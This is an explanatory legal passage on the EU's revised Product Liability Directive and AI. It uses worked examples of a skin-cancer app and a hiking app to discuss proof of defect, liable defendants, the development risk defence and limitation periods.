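The skin-cancer app from the previous section shows how these rules work together. A woman photographs a mole, and the app tells her not to worry. The app is a product because she is its user. Eight months later, a doctor diagnoses advanced melanoma. The app did not cause her cancer, so she can claim only for the harm caused by the delay in diagnosis.

She must first prove a defect, and the app's wrong answer alone does not prove one. Suppose the developer advertises that the app detects 95 out of 100 melanomas. It will miss five even when it works as advertised, and hers may be one of them.

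She therefore asks for disclosure. Her photograph, the app's answer and the hospital's diagnosis should make her claim plausible. If the developer refuses to comply with the court's order, the court presumes a defect. The developer might instead hand over test results showing that the app detects 95% of melanomas overall but only 70% on dark skin like hers, because the training data contained few photographs of such skin.

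She can now argue that the design is defective, since the developer sold the app to everyone and people with dark skin may expect it to work for them. She could also allege an instruction defect if the developer knew of the weakness and did not tell users. If the developer could have corrected the weakness through an update before she used the app, it cannot avoid liability by showing that nobody could expect better when the app first came out. It might still try the development risk defence, which concerns defects that nobody could have discovered.

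If the court is not fully persuaded, Article 10(4) allows the claimant to show merely that a defect is likely. An obvious malfunction would be harder to establish, because the app examined a photograph and gave an answer, as it normally does. She might also invoke Article 7(2)(i) and compare the app with a smoke alarm that fails to sound. The developer would reply that the app only advises people whether to see a doctor.

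The next step is to connect the defect with the missed melanoma. Out of 100 melanomas on dark skin, the app misses 30. If an app that met the expected standard would have missed five of those 30, the defect caused the other 25 misses. The chance that it caused the app to miss hers is therefore 25 in 30, or about 83%, which should satisfy a test of likelihood.

She must also link the missed melanoma to her injury. Late treatment is a typical result of a failure to detect cancer, so the presumption in Article 10(3) should help her. The European Law Institute thinks Article 10(4) may also be useful for defective medical AI. The developer could try to rebut the presumption with medical evidence that the cancer had already spread when she took the photograph.

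National law still decides some questions of causation, such as whether her choice not to see a doctor, made because of the app's advice, breaks the causal link. The institute cites a 2020 study by Christiane Wendehorst and Yannic Duller, which would treat people's foreseeable reactions to software as part of the software's operation. This approach is sensible for an app whose whole function is to influence whether users see a doctor, but the Directive does not state it.

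The phone's camera could also have had a defect that blurred the picture, and it might be impossible to establish whether the camera or the app caused the wrong answer. National laws differ considerably on such cases, so the woman might win in one country and lose in another on the same evidence.

### Are the rules strong enough?

Borghetti discussed disclosure and the presumptions only briefly in his 2023 article and analysed them in detail in his book chapter of that year. He thought they went in the right direction, because they would help some injured people without radically shifting the balance against producers. He also thought that the burden of proving a defect should stay with the claimant as a matter of principle.

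Some consumer and patient associations want courts to presume a defect whenever a product causes damage, leaving the producer to disprove it. Borghetti accepts that this may suit certain products or situations but finds it too radical for a law that covers all products. Making producers pay for all harm their products cause, defective or not, would go further still and require a complex set of defences so that, for example, a knife maker would not have to compensate everyone who cut a finger.

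In *New product liability in the Age of AI*, de Boiscuille (2026) argues for stronger rules. He agrees that the reform brings AI within product liability law, but thinks it is only partly adapted to the evidentiary and economic realities of the digital age. In his view, the EU has updated the old regime without changing its structure, and the regime is still limited in its ability to ensure effective compensation.

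The skin-cancer example supports both positions. The woman never has to explain how the model works, which might otherwise be impossible. But she needs the developer's test results, and probably a statistician to interpret them, before she can show that a defect is likely, and the Directive does not provide funding for the expert. Borghetti himself notes that claimants are typically individuals who are not used to going to court, while some of the companies they sue are very large, have sophisticated lawyers and are often in court.

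Borghetti's objection to reversing the burden of proof is also weaker if the reversal covers only a narrow class of products. He does not say whether AI is among the products for which a reversal might be suitable. A medical app would be a reasonable candidate, because its developer can measure the error rate across thousands of users, while a patient sees only her own result. However, only the EU could make that exception within the Directive's regime.

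## Who can be sued, and which defences remain

A claimant who can prove a defect still needs someone to sue. Borghetti thinks this is where EU product liability law fails most badly, and he bases that view on what the law is supposed to achieve.

### What the Directive is for

The Directive has two official aims, a common market and consumer protection, and Borghetti dismisses the first. He cites the EU rules on cross-border disputes and argues that national product liability laws had largely converged before 1985. The Directive also does not settle who finally bears the cost, because a shop or insurer that has compensated a victim recovers the money from the producer under national rules, which differ between countries.

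Consumer protection can mean fewer injuries or easier compensation, and Borghetti doubts that liability does much to prevent injuries. In economic theory, a company takes the same precautions under strict liability as under fault-based liability, because either way it would lose money by spending more to avoid an accident than the accident would cost. He also points to France, which made liability for road accidents much stricter in 1985 with no apparent effect on their number, whereas speed checks a few years later had a major effect. This comparison proves little by itself, because drivers are not manufacturers, but he also cites Polinsky and Shavell, who reviewed American studies and found no noticeable effect of product liability on accident rates.

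That leaves compensation as the useful thing the Directive can do. If it compensates hardly anyone, extending it to software achieves little.

### How few people use it

The best available count, from a 2018 evaluation by consultants for the Commission, is 547 product liability claims in member state courts between 2000 and 2016, or about 32 a year. Businesses and other interested parties estimated that 32% of disputes were resolved in court, which would make 1,709 claims in all, about 100 a year.

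Borghetti roughly estimates how often accidents caused by defective products lead to a claim. American authorities estimated nearly 13 million product-related injuries in the United States in 2022. If one in ten involved a defect, and Europe is similar, defective products cause more than 1.5 million accidents a year in the EU. If the figure is a more cautious one million, about one accident in 10,000 led to a claim.

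He admits that the estimate has no scientific value. The count of claims is also too low, since the consultants relied on incomplete databases that, for France, left out first-instance judgments. The 32% figure is doubtful because only about 1% of claims in England and Wales are thought to reach a judgment. If the rate were 1% everywhere, there would have been about 3,200 claims a year, still only one for every 300 accidents.

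His comparison with road accidents is less reliable. He estimates that French courts receive about 600 claims under the Directive's rules each year, against possibly more than 100,000 accidents caused by defects, a rate below 1%. The French rate for road accidents was about 9% in 2010. But if defects caused one product injury in a hundred rather than one in ten, the product rate would be about 6%, which would close most of the gap. Some victims also sue under other national rules, and social security or private insurance often pays for serious harm, so a low number of claims doesn't show how many people went without compensation.

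Of the 547 cases, only 21 involved a defendant from another member state and four (0.7%) a defendant from outside the EU. EU rules already let a victim sue a producer from another member state in the courts of the place where the harm occurred, so having to go to a foreign court cannot explain why so few cases involve one. Borghetti concludes that a producer who sells directly into another country is in practice immune. Part of the explanation may be that victims can often sue a local importer, or a local company that puts its name on the product, instead of the foreign producer. But where no such company exists, there is little sign that victims sue the producer.

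The Commission drew a much more favourable conclusion from the same evaluation. It relied on a survey in which 527 of the 657 respondents were businesses, their associations or insurers' associations, which have an interest in keeping claims down. The European Union still calls the old Directive an effective and important instrument in recital 3 of the new one.

Borghetti briefly considers repealing the Directive. He thinks repeal might be the soundest course but would be politically suicidal for the EU, so he asks for changes that would make people use it.

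The EU has at least provided for better data. Under Articles 19 and 20, member states must publish final appeal judgments, and the Commission must collect them in a public database and evaluate the Directive by December 2030. The database will not include settlements or cases that end at first instance, so the number of people who receive compensation will remain largely unknown.

### The order of liability

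Article 8 keeps the structure of the Commission proposal. The manufacturer comes first in the list of parties who can be liable, and most of the others become liable only if someone higher in the list is missing or outside the EU.

| Who | When they are liable |
|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Always |
| Maker of a defective component | If the component made the product defective and became part of it within the manufacturer's control |
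| Importer and authorised representative | If the manufacturer is outside the EU |
| Fulfilment service provider, which stores, packs or ships goods it does not own | If the manufacturer is outside the EU, with no representative and no importer based there |
| Distributor, such as a shop | If the victim cannot identify any of the above in the EU, and the distributor does not name one, or its own distributor, within a month of being asked |
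| Online platform | On the same conditions as a distributor, and only if an average consumer would believe that the platform, or someone under its control, supplied the product |

Two other rules add defendants to the first row. A company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as the manufacturer is liable as one. In 2022 the Court of Justice held, under similar wording in the 1985 Directive, that putting the name on the product is enough, even if the real maker's name also appears. A French company that sells a foreign chatbot under its own brand would therefore be an easy defendant to find. The same is true of a company that substantially modifies a foreign AI system without the original maker's involvement and then puts the result on the market.

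Borghetti thinks the victim needs an accessible defendant, normally one in their own country, but the law only provides one somewhere in the EU. If a French shop sells a defective heater made in Poland, the shop can avoid liability by naming the Polish manufacturer, and the buyer must then sue that manufacturer.

### Suing the seller

Borghetti proposes letting the victim sue whoever sold the product, or the platform through which they bought it, whether or not a manufacturer is available in the EU. The buyer has already dealt with the seller and can usually find it again.

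AP-HP's *CJCE 25 avril 2002 Commission des Communautés européennes contre République française* (2002) records that the Commission took France to court because its 1998 law made distributors liable in all cases on the same terms as producers. France lost and had to change the law. Denmark also had to give up strict liability for suppliers. Buyers in France can still use the separate warranty for latent defects, so Borghetti goes too far when he says people without an accessible defendant under the Directive have no remedy at all.

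Borghetti argues that strict liability means a shop is liable even if it could not inspect what it sells, which is the usual objection. The EU makes importers liable, although they usually cannot inspect products either. It also makes fulfilment service providers liable, although they have even less control over products, whereas a shop can at least choose what to stock.

In the French case, the Court of Justice also objected that suing the distributor leads to two lawsuits, one by the victim and another by the distributor against the producer. Borghetti accepts the extra cost because victims hardly ever sue foreign producers directly, so without a claim against the distributor there would often be no lawsuit at all. A distributor also has lawyers and usually a contract with its supplier, and it can stop selling the product.

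For platforms, Borghetti relies on two recent California appeal decisions holding that Amazon could be liable for defective products sold by others on its site. A platform knows its sellers, takes fees from them and can require them to buy insurance or agree to reimburse it. The need for liability is greatest online, where unsafe goods are common. In 2020, the European consumer organisation BEUC bought 250 products from online marketplaces, choosing ones that looked risky, and found that 66% failed EU safety rules.

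Some authors worry that this liability would favour Amazon over small platforms that cannot control their sellers. Borghetti replies that every kind of business has stronger and weaker firms, and that the worst affected platforms would be those selling too many defective products. This does not fully answer the worry, because a small platform with an ordinary share of defective goods might still be unable to pay compensation for one serious injury. Compulsory insurance might help, but the Directive does not require it.

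He also argues that liability would push platforms to police their sellers, which is in some tension with his earlier view that liability has little influence on companies. His case is stronger when it rests on compensation alone, since a platform can pay a victim whether or not it changes its behaviour.

The EU rejected both demands. Distributors and platforms are still liable only as a last resort, and because Article 3 forbids stricter national rules, France cannot bring back its old law. But the adopted text improves on the proposal in one respect. Under the proposal, a distributor could escape liability by naming its supplier, even if that supplier was outside the EU. Article 8(3) now requires it to name a liable business established in the EU or "its own distributor", and the Directive's definition of a distributor excludes manufacturers. Read literally, a shop or platform that can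 name only a manufacturer outside the EU does not escape liability.

### A constructed example: the hiking app

Suppose a woman in Lyon buys a hiking app through an app store run by an Irish company. The developer is based outside the EU and has no office or representative in the EU. The app uses an AI model to plan routes and sends her down a slope that its map marks as impassable. She falls and breaks her hip. Assume she can prove that the app was defective and that the defect caused her fall.

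The developer is liable as the manufacturer. But if a French court orders it to pay, the claimant may have to enforce the judgment in the developer's own country, and a small developer may have no money.

She could argue that the store is an importer, which Article 4 defines as anyone who places a product from a non-EU country on the EU market. The importer does not have to buy the product first. It also no longer has to be based in the EU, a condition in the proposal that had puzzled Borghetti. The store will reply that the developer supplies the app and the store only runs the marketplace. The store probably has the better argument, because the Directive has a separate rule for platforms.

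The app store is unlikely to be a fulfilment service provider, which must offer at least two of four services: warehousing, packaging, addressing and dispatching. A court could perhaps treat hosting an app and sending it to a phone as two of these, but the drafters seem to have had parcels in mind.

She then asks the store to name a liable business in the EU. The store has a month to reply and can name only the foreign developer. On the literal reading, that is not enough. She must still show that an average consumer would think the store, or someone under its control, supplied the app. If the page clearly names the developer as the seller, she will probably lose. She has a better chance if the store promotes the app as its own choice and mentions the developer only in small print.

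Her best defendant may be the company that made the AI model, if it has an office in the EU. The model is a component of the app, so its maker is liable if the model was defective and made the app defective. However, under Article 11(1)(f), the maker is not liable if it proves that the app's design caused the defect, for example because the developer never passed the map's warnings to the model.

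If all these claims fail, Article 8(5) allows France to pay her from a compensation scheme but does not require it to have one. In the French version of its proposal published by the Sénat, the Commission aimed to ensure that a business in the EU could always be held liable for products bought directly from manufacturers outside the EU. EUbusiness reported that the finished Directive achieves this, including for sales through online platforms, but the example shows that it may not always do so.

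Under Borghetti's rule, she would sue the store straight away, and the store could try to recover the money from the developer's future sales. An app store that reviews apps before releasing them and can remove them afterwards is also a better candidate for this liability than many marketplaces. But the rule requires an intermediary, and if she had used a foreign chatbot directly through her web browser, there would have been no store to sue.

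### The development risk defence

Borghetti thinks the Directive has too many defences and that each gives defendants another point to dispute. Article 11 of the adopted text lists seven, including one for defects that result from complying with legal requirements. A court may also reduce compensation if the victim was at fault, but not because a third party, such as a hacker, contributed to the damage.

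Of the defences, Borghetti most wants to remove the development risk defence as a source of disputes. It covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the knowledge of the time. The defendant has to prove that the defect was undiscoverable, and what the particular company knew is irrelevant.

The defence rarely succeeds. Borghetti found one judgment, from 2021, in which France's highest civil court accepted it. That case concerned a manufacturing defect, to which the defence may not even apply. A few French appeal courts have also accepted it, all in cases about the same medicine and mostly because the claimants did not contest it. Information is now easy to find, and judges who know how an accident happened tend to think that someone could have foreseen it.

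French defendants often plead the development risks defence. The parties then argue at length over what scientists knew years earlier, and the prospect of that argument can discourage victims from suing. Borghetti does not measure how often this happens, and most of the evidence would be in settlements and abandoned claims that nobody records.

Borghetti also argues that if an AI product can learn and behave in ways nobody predicted, unpredictability is a typical risk of that product, and the company that chose to sell it should bear the risk.

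Supporters of the defence argue that insurers cannot cover risks that nobody can predict. Borghetti answers that insurers do not foresee particular design defects either, and that undiscoverable ones are too rare to affect premiums much. Supporters also fear that without it companies would stop developing new medicines and technologies. He doubts that companies give much thought to liability for a hypothetical defect when they decide what to develop, and notes that governments found ways to protect the makers of Covid-19 vaccines.

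Borghetti's reply on insurance is weaker for AI than for older products. It relies on undiscoverable defects being rare, but he assumes that unpredictable behaviour is a normal feature of AI. If such defects became common, premiums could rise significantly, though that may still be a fair price for selling unpredictable products.

The size of the problem also depends on how courts describe the defect. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the particular route the hiking app chose. But if developers knew that such models sometimes ignore warnings on a map, the defect was discoverable, and the defence should fail. If courts describe defects this generally, few harmful errors by today's AI systems would be undiscoverable.

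The Commission proposed abolishing countries' right to opt out of the development risk defence. The European Parliament and Council kept the defence but still allow some opt-outs. Under Article 18, a country can keep an existing exclusion if it notifies the Commission by 9 December 2026. It can also introduce a new one, but only for specific categories of products, such as medical AI, and only if this serves the public interest and is proportionate. It must then notify the Commission and wait up to six months for an opinion.

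Article 11(1)(e) also refers to knowledge while the manufacturer controls the product. For a chatbot that its provider still updates, the sensible reading is that the defence fails if the defect was discoverable at any time before the accident. The wording is less clear than it should be because it joins the date of sale and the period of control with "or".

France has a limited exclusion for damage caused by parts of the human body or products made from them. The Conseil constitutionnel (2023) examined an earlier version of it, the former Article 1386-12 of the Civil Code. It is unclear whether the government intends to extend the exclusion to AI or anything else, and Kowalski's report on the justice ministry's draft does not mention the defence. France also once let producers use the defence only if they had taken steps against the consequences of a defect, but it lost on that point too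 in 2002. The new rules on control and missing updates bring back part of that idea for software.

### The ten-year limit

Borghetti would also abolish the ten-year limit, or long-stop period, for bodily injury, and if he had to choose, he would do this before removing the development risk defence. The limit applies even if the victim could not yet have known of the injury. He is unconvinced by the official reason for it, that safety standards rise over time, because courts already judge a product by the standards of its own time. In *Howald Moor* (2014), a Swiss case, the European Court of Human Rights held that a similar ten-year limit violated the right to a fair trial because it had expired before the victim could know that he was ill.

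The Commission proposed a 15-year limit on claims for injuries that take a long time to appear, which Borghetti considered too short. Article 17 now allows 25 years. This is a large concession, but it still excludes someone who falls ill after 30 years. It may also exclude someone who knew of the illness but could not connect it with the product, because the extension applies only where the delay is due to the "latency of a personal injury".

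According to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), France's highest civil court confirmed in November 2023 that victims can also sue a producer for fault, for example for keeping a product in circulation after learning of its defect. The Directive's expiry period does not apply to such a claim, but the victim has to prove the fault.

Injuries caused by software usually appear quickly, and the product's age is more likely to prevent a claim. The ten-year period restarts after a substantial modification but not after an ordinary update. Suppose a carmaker still controls the software in a twelve-year-old car and fails to repair a dangerous fault in the brakes. A driver who crashes knows of the injury at once, so the 25-year period for latent injuries does not apply, and the claim under the Directive has already expired.
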